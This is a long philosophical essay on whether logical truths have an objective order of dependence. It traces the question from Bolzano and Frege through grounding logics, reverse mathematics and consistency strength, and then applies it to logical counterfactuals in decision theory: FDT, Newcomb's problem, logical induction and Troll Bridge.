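Bolzano suggested some signs by which we might recognise the grounds of a mathematical truth. None of the truths that support it is more complex than it is. Each ground is the simplest of all the propositions equivalent to it, and the grounds are the most general truths from which one can deduce the consequence. The deduction has no unnecessary premises. He used these conditions to argue that if you keep asking for the grounds of a mathematical truth, you always reach truths without grounds after finitely many steps. He thought there must be several such basic truths, since he couldn't see how all the others could follow from just one.

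These conditions rule out several of the tricks that reversed the order by proof length. If we add "2 + 2 = 4 and 7 is prime" to PA as an axiom, this conjunction has a one-line proof, but it doesn't ground "7 is prime" because it is more complex. For the same reason, axioms padded with "and 0 = 0" can't be grounds. If we add 2 + 2 = 4 by itself, Bolzano can reply that a basic truth is one that has no ground, and that making a truth an axiom doesn't remove its ground.

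The conditions also seem to settle whether completeness or the intermediate value theorem comes first, although each implies the other in ordered fields. Bolzano, who published a proof of the theorem in 1817, held that such a proof can't appeal to geometry or motion. It also has to use some property that distinguishes the real numbers from the rationals. If the ground is the simplest of the equivalent truths, the cut property, which Propp prefers, is a good candidate. It involves only numbers and their order, while the intermediate value theorem also involves continuous functions.

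But this verdict depends on which concepts are simple. Bolzano believed that every concept consists of simple ones, and he thought "object" and "attribute" were probably among them, but he had no full list. Without one, we can't count the simple concepts in a truth, just as we can't measure description length without choosing a machine. Bolzano would say that the list exists whether or not we know it, so our ignorance doesn't make the order relative. But we can't use the order to settle a disagreement until we know the list.

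Bolzano had doubts as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him admitting that "Almost everything I advance in this part is tinged with uncertainty". He even wondered whether grounding was only the ordering of truths that lets us deduce as many truths as possible from the fewest simple premises. The objective order would then just be the order of the most efficient axiomatization. Since Gödel, we know that no consistent list of axioms that a machine can recognise yields all the truths of arithmetic, and that adding another true axiom can always yield more. The aims of having few premises and many conclusions therefore compete, and someone has to decide how much each matters.

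Betti argues that Bolzano wanted to reduce grounding to a form of deducibility and failed mainly for technical reasons. On her reading, he was trying to describe explanatory proofs in an ideal science, where every truth follows from fundamental ones, rather than to capture the everyday word "because". This makes his theory more relevant to mathematics, but it also means the order has to come from the structure of the science, not from our feeling that one thing explains another.

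### Frege's concession

The logician Gottlob Frege also believed that truths depend on one another independently of what anyone knows. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he wrote that a proof should not only remove doubt but also show how truths depend on each other. He proposed finding out what kind of truth a theorem is by tracing its justification back to primitive truths.

In his 1914 lecture notes *Logic in Mathematics*, however, Frege allowed that a truth can be an axiom in one system and a theorem in another. Suppose we can't prove A or B from the truths C, D and E alone, but can prove B if we add A, and A if we add B. Then we can take either A or B as an axiom and prove the other. For example, A could be completeness and B the intermediate value theorem, with the laws of ordered fields as C, D and E.

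Frege held that an axiom had to be true and certain without proof, so he didn't think we could choose any axioms we like. But if two truths both meet these conditions, his account doesn't determine which comes first. Dependence may still have one true direction that the choice of system hides, but anyone who claims this needs an additional criterion, such as Bolzano's simplicity.

### Rules for "and" and "or"

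Kit Fine, Fabrice Correia, Francesca Poggiolesi and others have more recently developed logics of ground, with exact rules for how the truth of a compound statement depends on its parts. In Fine's version, the main rules are:

- If A and B are both true, they together ground "A and B".
- If A is true, it grounds "A or B", and if B is true, it does so too.
- If A is true, it grounds "not not A".

Bolzano accepted an instance of the rule for "and". He thought that "Socrates was an Athenian and a philosopher" is grounded in "Socrates was an Athenian" and "Socrates was a philosopher".

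In the statement "either 2 + 2 = 4 and 7 is prime, or 7 is even", the facts that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 7 is prime together ground their conjunction, which in turn grounds the whole statement. "7 is even" does not help ground it because it is false. This order is the same whatever axioms we use.

The order of ground can be the opposite of the order by proof length. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. "Either Goldbach's conjecture is true or it isn't" has a very short proof in ordinary logic. But whichever half is true grounds the whole statement, so the true half comes first, even though nobody has proved it. This fits Aristotle's distinction between what we know first and what comes first by nature, since we can know the whole statement long before we know which half is true.

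Logicians disagree about some of the rules. If A and B are both true, Fine counts A alone, B alone, and the two together as complete grounds of "A or B". That conflicts with Bolzano's claim that a truth has only one complete ground. For Poggiolesi, A and B together are the ground if both are true, and A alone is the ground only if B is false.

Philosophers disagree more about general statements. Under Fine's rules, a general truth is grounded in its individual cases, so the equations 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and so on come before "$x + 0 = x$ for every number $x$". Bolzano says that mathematical truths are grounded in the most general truths from which one can deduce them, which suggests the opposite order. In the Dublin proof of 2 + 2 = 4, the general statement was an axiom and 2 + 0 = 2 followed from it. There is a reason for each view, since a general truth seems both to consist of its cases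 and to explain why they all hold.

If Fine is right, the order covers facts that have no proof in a particular system. The grounds of Con(PA), for example, are the facts that no PA proof of 0 = 1 has code 0, that none has code 1, and so on for every number. PA proves each of these facts, but not Con(PA) itself.

The rules can also produce loops. Betti notes that for Bolzano, one consequence of every truth is the statement that it is true. Let S be "some statement is true". Then S helps to ground "S is true". But "S is true" gives an example of a true statement, so it grounds S by the usual rule for "some". Kit Fine published puzzles of this kind in 2010. To avoid such loops, we have to restrict one of the rules or limit which statements "some" covers. Bolzano considered "there is something" a basic truth, so he couldn't have accepted the usual rule for "some" without exceptions.

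### Equivalent sentences

The statements "7 is prime" and "7 is prime and 7 is prime" are logically equivalent, but the rule for "and" puts the first before the second. If they express the same fact, that fact comes before itself, so defenders of the rule have to say that they express different facts. The order then depends on how facts are built from parts.

The order among truths can depend on the choice of language. Suppose two programs, P and Q, can each output "cooperate" or "defect", and both output "cooperate". One language has simple sentences for "P cooperates" and "Q cooperates", and defines "P and Q match" as "both cooperate or neither does". By the rules, "Q cooperates" then comes before "P and Q match".

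A second language has simple sentences for "P cooperates" and "P and Q match". It defines "Q cooperates" as "either P cooperates and they match, or P doesn't cooperate and they don't match". For the same programs, the same rules now put "P and Q match" before "Q cooperates", reversing the order.

Bolzano would reply that propositions have their own structure, which at most one of the languages reflects. It seems natural for a fact about one program to come before a comparison of two. But for identical programs, it also seems natural to start with the match, since you can know that their outputs match without knowing either output. Aristotle might point out that this makes the match prior only in relation to us, not by nature. Either way, we need to know which propositions are simple before the rules can order the facts that matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins.

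### Normal proofs

Proof theory offers another way to find the structure. In natural deduction, a system that Gentzen developed alongside the sequent calculus, each connective has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. For example, the introduction rule for "and" lets you infer "A and B" from the separate statements A and B, and an elimination rule lets you infer A from "A and B". A proof that uses these two rules in turn takes a detour through a more complex statement to get back to A. A normal proof has no such detours.

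Bolzano's conditions resemble this requirement, since they also exclude unnecessary premises and supporting truths that are more complex than the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian Jan Šebestík, who thought that Bolzano's ideas pointed towards Gentzen's normal proofs. A normal proof that only introduces connectives builds its conclusion from simpler truths, as grounding is supposed to do. If all explanatory proofs were of this kind, we could check the objective order from their structure. They might be enormously long, like other proofs without lemmas, but their length wouldn't affect which truths ground others.

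Being normal isn't enough, however, because a normal proof can run from a compound truth to one of its parts, as the one-step proof from "7 is prime and 7 is odd" to "7 is prime" does. We could count only the steps that introduce connectives, but then we are back to rules like Fine's and gain little from proof theory. Dubucs and Lapointe, in *On Bolzano's Alleged Explicativism*, also see problems with the idea that the best proofs reflect the order of grounding. They argue for a sharper separation between how we come to know a truth and what grounds it.

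Arithmetic is a harder test. The equations 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4 contain no connectives, so the rules for "and" and "or" leave them unordered. We might have expected an order, since the adding program computes 2 + 1 on the way to 2 + 2. The rules also leave Eisenstat's two multiplications unordered, but in that case the lack of order seems right.

We could add a rule based on the definition of addition. PA defines $x + y'$ as $(x + y)'$, so we could say that 2 + 1 = 3 grounds 2 + 2 = 4. But we could equally define addition by $0 + y = y$ and $x' + y = (x + y)'$. Then 1 + 2 = 3 grounds 2 + 2 = 4, and 0 + 2 = 2 grounds 1 + 2 = 3, so 2 + 1 = 3 isn't in the chain. Both definitions give the same sums, but under the second, neither 2 + 1 = 3 nor 2 + 2 = 4 comes before the other.

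For a fact about a particular program's output, we don't have to choose a definition. The fact is about that program, so the program's own run is a natural candidate for the ground, with each machine state coming before the next. This is the clearest case in which grounding covers the facts decision theorists need and gives them an order. But grounding, like data flow, doesn't place one agent's run before its twin's.

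### Reverse mathematics

Mathematical logic has orders that are more precise than grounding. In the 1970s, the logician Harvey Friedman started reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, and Stephen Simpson developed it further. Logicians start from a weak base theory and try to prove both the theorem from the axiom and the axiom from the theorem. The usual base theory, RCA₀, roughly allows only those sets of numbers whose members a computer program could identify. One theorem is at least as strong as another if it implies the other over this base.

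The intermediate value theorem has a proof in RCA₀, but the principle that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound does not. A program can run all programs side by side and add $1/2^n$ to a running total whenever program number $n$ halts. The totals form a bounded sequence, but from its least upper bound you could work out which programs halt, and no computer can do that in general. By contrast, if a computer can calculate a continuous function that changes sign, a computer can also calculate one of the function's zeros. By this measure, completeness for sequences is strictly stronger than the intermediate value theorem, whereas Propp's comparison of ordered fields makes completeness and the theorem equivalent. These results don't conflict, because the two methods hold different things fixed.

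Even within reverse mathematics, changing the base theory can reverse the order of two principles. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if you colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has pairs of only one colour. Weak König's lemma states that an infinite tree has an infinite path if no point has more than two branches. Neither implies the other over the base theory RCA₀. If we add "if Ramsey's theorem for pairs holds, so does weak König's lemma" to RCA₀, Ramsey's theorem becomes strictly stronger. If we add the converse instead, weak König's lemma does. Both additions are true, since both principles are true in ordinary mathematics.

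Nobody would use these base theories, so a defender could insist on RCA₀. That wouldn't help decision theorists. RCA₀ proves the output of every program that halts, so all of these facts are equally strong. Implication also gives the wrong kind of order, because one theorem can imply another without being the reason for it.

### Consistency strength

Set theorists compare whole theories by consistency strength. Theory T is at least as strong as theory S if a base theory proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent". For example, if PA with Con(PA) is consistent, it is strictly stronger than PA. Systems that add large cardinal axioms are much stronger than both. These axioms assert that there are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms of set theory to prove they exist.

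Someone looking for a canonical order might be impressed that any two large cardinal axioms can generally be compared in this one, even though the axioms come from areas as different as measure theory and graph colouring. Many logicians think that all natural theories form a single line, although they know of artificial exceptions. Friedman has called the apparent comparability of natural theories "one of the great mysteries" of the foundations of mathematics. John Steel has described the hierarchy as "the one road upward", and some philosophers see it as a guide to which axioms are true.

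Some changes to a theory also alter proof lengths without changing its place in the order. ZFC, the set theory that Pudlak calls ZF, has the same consistency strength as Gödel-Bernays set theory, even though some proofs are enormously shorter in one than in the other. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, points out that the two are separated by a closely related order, based on whether one theory can interpret another.

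Hamkins also challenges the claim that natural theories are linearly ordered by strength. As $n$ grows, the statement "there are at least $n$ inaccessible cardinals" (one kind of large cardinal) becomes stronger. But we often describe a large $n$ by saying how to compute it, and Hamkins constructs programs for which ZFC can't determine which output would be larger. Using these outputs as values of $n$ gives statements with incomparable strengths.

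Another of his examples changes only how someone lists the axioms. A cautious person might list the axioms of ZFC one by one but stop on finding a proof from ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. If no such proof exists, the list contains exactly the axioms of ZFC. Yet "the cautious list is consistent" is a strictly weaker statement than "ZFC is consistent".

This is because ZFC can't rule out that the list stops early. If it did stop, it would contain only finitely many axioms, and ZFC can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent. We could then infer nothing about the rest of ZFC from the list's consistency. An even more cautious person would also stop on finding a proof that there is a proof of inconsistency. The statement that this new list is consistent is weaker still, and the weakening can continue forever. All these lists contain the same axioms, so consistency strength depends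 on how someone describes a theory as well as on the theory itself.

Hamkins argues that the cautious lists are natural, since a proof that our axioms are inconsistent would make us stop and reconsider them. Others might find the lists contrived because nobody presents ZFC this way. Hamkins would rather we say precisely which mathematical features we want than argue about what is natural. Until someone does, the single line depends on a judgement about which descriptions count, like the judgement about which machines are reasonable.

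The order also depends on the base theory. PA, PA with Con(PA), and the next few systems in that series have different strengths if PA is the base. ZFC proves that they are all consistent, so they have equal strength if ZFC is the base.

Consistency strength distinguishes some facts about programs, but not the ones decision theorists most need. Saying that a theory is consistent is equivalent to saying that a program searching it for a contradiction never halts. Facts about programs that never halt can therefore have any consistency strength, and some are incomparable. But PA, like RCA₀, proves the output of every program that halts, so facts about the outputs of any two agents that eventually make a choice have the same, lowest strength.

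## What becomes of logical dependence if the order is relative?

Decision theorists need to know which logical facts would be different if an agent's decision were different, but they don't need to rank every pair of facts. The clearest example is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to causal decision theory. An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

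Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both calculators are pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because if the buyer of one had chosen a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

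If two systems compute exactly the same thing, we don't need an order, because both express the same logical fact. Adding an axiom or changing the machine doesn't turn it into two facts. But someone who predicts a choice from notes or facial expressions computes something different from the person who makes the choice. The prediction and the choice are then separate facts, and we need to know whether one depends on the other.

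Ideally, FDT would have an operation for supposing any logical statement to be true and working out what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares can't define one, so they use their Pearl-style diagram instead, and someone has to supply its arrows. They regard this as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, even though that supposition may well be contradictory.

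MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the information that different decision theories require. In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what you would expect on learning that you had taken it, so you can gather the data by watching similar agents. For causal decision theory, you can run an experiment that randomly assigns actions to similar agents. For FDT, you would have to find out what would happen if every copy of a program gave a different output, and nobody can say how to do that even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that finding this out would require "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

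### Newcomb's problem with two orders

In Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem for two agents, Carl and Fiona, whom we can treat as differing only in where they place the prediction. Carl places it before his choice, so he holds it fixed. If $p$ is the probability that box B is full, he expects $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars from taking one box and $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ from taking both, so he takes both whatever $p$ is.

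Fiona places the prediction after the output of her decision function, so it changes when she imagines a different output. Her expected payoffs in dollars are:

- One box: $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$
- Both boxes: $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$

Fiona takes one box. The predictor can usually foresee both choices, so agents like Fiona get $990,000 on average and agents like Carl get $11,000.

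If an agent ordered these facts by proof length, its choice could depend on which lemmas it had available, even though the lemmas change nothing about the boxes. It would reason like Carl if a lemma about the predictor's program shortened the proof of what she predicts, and like Fiona if a lemma about its own program shortened the proof of what it chooses.

Ordering the facts by when someone computes them doesn't help Fiona either. The predictor has to finish before she chooses, so the prediction comes first in this order, but she needs the output of her decision function to come before the prediction.

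### A predictor with a stronger logic

Demski's essay on logical time describes a case where the agent gets the order wrong by relying on its own formal system. Suppose, in his toy model based on proof length, that the agent reasons in PA and the predictor in a stronger system, such as second-order arithmetic. The predictor finds a 100-line proof of what the agent will do, while the shortest proof in PA has a billion lines (both numbers are invented).

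The predictor's search is short, so the agent can trace it in PA and prove what she predicts in far fewer than a billion lines. Ordered by length of proof in PA, the prediction therefore comes before the choice. The agent concludes that it can't influence the prediction and takes both boxes. From outside, we can see that it would do better by acting as though it controlled the prediction.

Gödel's speedup theorem shows that, for some theorems, the gap is more than wide enough to cover the cost of tracing the search.

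Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions, proof length and logical strength. An agent that can examine longer proofs is later in the first dimension, and a predictor with a stronger logic is later in the second, so each can be later than the other in one dimension.

He also claims that logical induction, the market-like method on which Appel built counterfactual induction, merges the two dimensions. Logical induction eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict, so extra computing time can substitute for extra axioms.

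### Belief can run ahead of proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts with a process that publishes a growing list of theorems. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Each day, a market sets new prices for shares in statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false.

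A logical inductor is a computable market that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. A trader exploits the market if, over all the outcomes that the theorems published so far leave open, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem is on the list, gain 50 cents every day without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents.

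A logical inductor also comes to assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \ldots$ be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ approaches \$1 as $n$ grows. Otherwise the price would fall short of \$1 by at least some fixed amount, say 5 cents, again and again. A trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents, and repeat, without ever risking more than the first dollar.

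One of their examples is a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof shows this for every input. For large $n$, the inductor assigns probability close to 1 by day $n$ to the claim that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2, perhaps millions of days before the program could finish running.

This supports Demski's claim in at least some cases. One example is Parikh's statements that no proof in PA of size $n$ or less ends in 0 = 1. As $n$ grows, their proofs need more and more lines in PA but not in second-order arithmetic. If PA is consistent, all of the statements are still theorems of PA, and they are easy to write down. So an inductor that is given only PA's theorems learns to believe them on time, without adopting Con(PA) as an axiom.

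We could therefore say that one fact comes before another if a logical inductor becomes confident of it sooner, though different inductors can order the same facts differently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23.

This is enough to reverse the order of any two theorems. Suppose an inductor's price for A settles near $1 before its price for B does. If we change all the prices before some day by which both have settled, so that B costs $1 and A costs nothing, the result is another logical inductor, and its price for B settles first. In every inductor given the theorems of PA, the price of each theorem converges to $1, so the limiting prices don't put the theorems in any order.

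Even the length of a "day" is a choice. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the restriction to polynomial-time traders "rather arbitrary". If you look at an ordinary inductor's prices only on certain days, spaced further and further apart, you get an inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit.

So logical induction may combine Demski's two dimensions into one, but the resulting order is specific to the inductor used. Demski adds that an early forecast of a later agent can always be wrong, so the later agent contributes some information of its own and there is no strict loop. The agent still has to decide whether to treat the forecast as fixed, as Carl does, or as dependent on its choice, as Fiona does.

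### Making dependence relative to the reasoner

If the order depends on who is reasoning, perhaps logical dependence does too. Demski defends a view like this in a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), and notes that it sounds similar to what Jessica Taylor calls "counterfactual nonrealism". He compares counterfactuals with probabilities. Under probability theory, people can disagree about how likely it is to rain tomorrow, but each person's probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to 1. Likewise, people might reasonably hold different beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently, as long as those beliefs obey certain rules.

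A minimal rule is that if you believe an action would lead to a result, and you take that action, then the result must happen. This rule tests only your beliefs about the action you take. Demski shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem that has $1 in box A, either $10 or nothing in box B, and a perfect predictor. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes one box.

| Hypothesis | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
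|---|---|---|
| The prediction is fixed, as Carl thinks | $10q$ | $1 + 10q$ |
| The prediction depends on the choice, as Fiona thinks | 10 | 1 |

If the agent is certain to take one box, then $q = 1$ and both hypotheses correctly predict a payoff of $10. They still differ on whether taking both boxes would have paid $11 or $1, which the agent never observes. If it is certain to take both boxes, both hypotheses predict a payoff of $1 but differ on what taking one box would have paid. The minimal rule therefore allows both hypotheses, however often the agent plays.

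Eisenstat once favoured something like this permissive view, but came to agree with Demski's argument against it. The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them all. Demski claims he can construct one against any agent whose expected payoff if it were to take an action differs from its expected payoff on learning that it has taken it. If the two expectations must match, anyone who accepts that the predictor is right 99% of the time gets Fiona's numbers. Dependence is still subjective in principle, but people who agree about the statistics should also agree about Newcomb's problem.

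But we can't define the first expectation as the second, because this brings back the problem from Eisenstat's first counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture. Demski's test case is a related puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. But if the agent crosses and its logic, say PA, is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

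1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10. An agent that acts on its proofs would then cross only if PA were inconsistent.
2. In that case the troll would destroy the bridge, so crossing would indeed give −10.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning. It therefore proves "if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10, so the agent stays put.

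If PA is consistent, the agent could have crossed safely. Demski suggests letting it expect 10 from crossing even if it has a proof that crossing gives −10. The agent might then cross for a good reason despite the proof, so step 1 fails, and so does the rest of the argument. Without that proof, the two expectations don't have to differ, and the agent can avoid the Dutch book. Demski admits that he hasn't yet constructed a theory that works like this in general.

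Satanove suggests a simpler way to make the order relative, which is to have logical time describe how an agent learns theorems. This approach has trouble with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million in box B already knows what she predicted, so the prediction comes first in its order of learning, and it takes both boxes. With figures like those MacDermott and colleagues give, such agents average about $11,000, while agents that would leave the $1,000 behind average about $990,000.

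This is why Eisenstat thought an agent sometimes has to consider alternatives to facts it already knows. But the example won't persuade everyone. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the most common view is that you should take both boxes when you can see the million.

### Agreeing on an order

Perhaps agents could agree on an order among logical facts, just as drivers agree on which side of the road to use. The drivers' agreement is useful even though nothing in nature determines the side.

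In the comments on Demski's first essay, dranorter gave an example where this would help. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift into the city, but the driver is an expert at detecting lies and sees that the promise is false. To get a second chance, the hitchhiker has to show that he has learned from the failure and is now logically later than the person who lied. If he and the driver used the same notion of logical time and knew it, showing this might be like proving that you remember an event by mentioning a detail. But dranorter doubted that agents would always be willing or able to use a shared notion.

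Whether they are willing depends on the game. The predictor in Newcomb's problem only wants to be right, and she is right 99% of the time about both Carl and Fiona, so she has no reason to object to Fiona's order. In the game of chicken, each driver wants to be the earlier one, who goes straight while the other adapts. Suppose going straight is worth 3 if the other driver swerves, swerving alone is worth 1, and a crash is worth 0. If both drivers insist on being earlier, they crash. Agreeing on either order would be better for both, but the earlier driver would get 3 and the later one only 1, so they have reason to agree on an order and also reason to disagree about which.

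Agents may arrive at a shared pattern by learning. The post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives a qualified result of this kind for agents that use logical inductors. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow theirs. A traffic light is such a signal for two drivers at a crossing.

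But that wouldn't help the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player can always gain by ignoring a signal to cooperate. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each of them 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. If the twins settled on this pattern, they would agree, but each would be treating the other's move as fixed, as Carl treats the prediction. So agreement isn't enough, because some conventions are better for everyone than others.

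### Judging an order by its results

That suggests choosing the order that gives the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how much their followers get on average over repeated encounters with a problem. They argue that you would be pleased to hear your daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want.

One objection is that every decision rule does well in some problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine agents that always choose the action that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly those agents. Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor rewards agents for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes she thinks you will take, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

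A more serious objection is that ranking orders by their results already relies on counterfactuals. Suppose 1,000 agents reason like Carl and 1,000 like Fiona, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

| Agents who reason like | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 10 agents get $1,001,000 each | 990 agents get $1,000 each | $11,000 |
| Fiona | 990 agents get $1,000,000 each | 10 agents get nothing | $990,000 |

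Agents like Fiona got $979,000 more on average than agents like Carl. But among agents who faced a full box, those like Carl got $1,000 more, and the same was true among those who faced an empty box. To decide which comparison matters, we need to know whether Carl's box would have been full if he had reasoned like Fiona. That depends on whether the prediction comes before or after the choice, which is what we wanted to learn from the results.

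Yudkowsky and Soares run into the same problem when they consider a variant of FDT. In this variant, an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if its own function had a different output. This sounds less contradictory, but the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts it had predicted the other function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the variant doesn't solve the problem.

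The charge fails in one situation, where an engineer is building an agent that the predictor will examine only after it is finished. The engineer's choice of program then has an ordinary causal effect on the prediction, so causal decision theory also recommends building an agent like Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that an agent that follows causal decision theory would commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction. In cases like these, we can rank orders by their results without logical counterfactuals.

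This doesn't extend to every case FDT is meant to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that two species could develop the same decision theory independently. If an engineer on one planet builds an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent from the other planet, her decision has no effect on how the aliens build theirs. To predict the results of each design, she has to know whether the aliens' decision depends logically on her own.

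### Doing without logical counterfactuals

The remaining option is to give up logical counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". An agent that follows this theory evaluates a decision rule, such as "take only box B, even if I can see that it is full", by how well it would expect to do if it learned that it follows that rule. It leaves its observations out of this calculation, so it chooses as if it were picking the rule in advance. The calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities and requires no order among logical facts.

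This theory gives the same answers as FDT in Newcomb's problem, its transparent version, and the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the two seem to differ only on problems whose definition philosophers question.

One of these is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion (these two percentages are invented). Smokers then have a 20.6% chance of avoiding cancer, and non-smokers have a 79.4% chance. An agent that decides by these conditional probabilities values smoking at $207,000 and not smoking at $794,000, so it gives up something harmless that it enjoys. FDT recommends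 smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision.

Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that an agent usually knows how much it wants to smoke. If the lesion affects behaviour only through this desire, the choice provides no further evidence about the lesion, and the agent can smoke. Whether this always works is part of the dispute about how to define the problem.

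Conditional probabilities are also undefined for actions that an agent is certain not to take, because the standard definition divides by the probability of the action, which is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent that is certain it will take both boxes can't evaluate the alternative, so it takes both.

Eisenstat's first example combines this problem with the choice of axioms. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and PA proves that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose two theorists evaluate action 1 by conditional probability after logical induction has reached its limit. The theorist who uses PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, so she gives action 1 a positive probability and expects it to pay 0. The theorist who uses PA with Con(PA) is certain that the agent won't take action 1, so she gets no answer. They evaluate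 the same action differently because they started from different axioms, even though neither has put the logical facts in any order.
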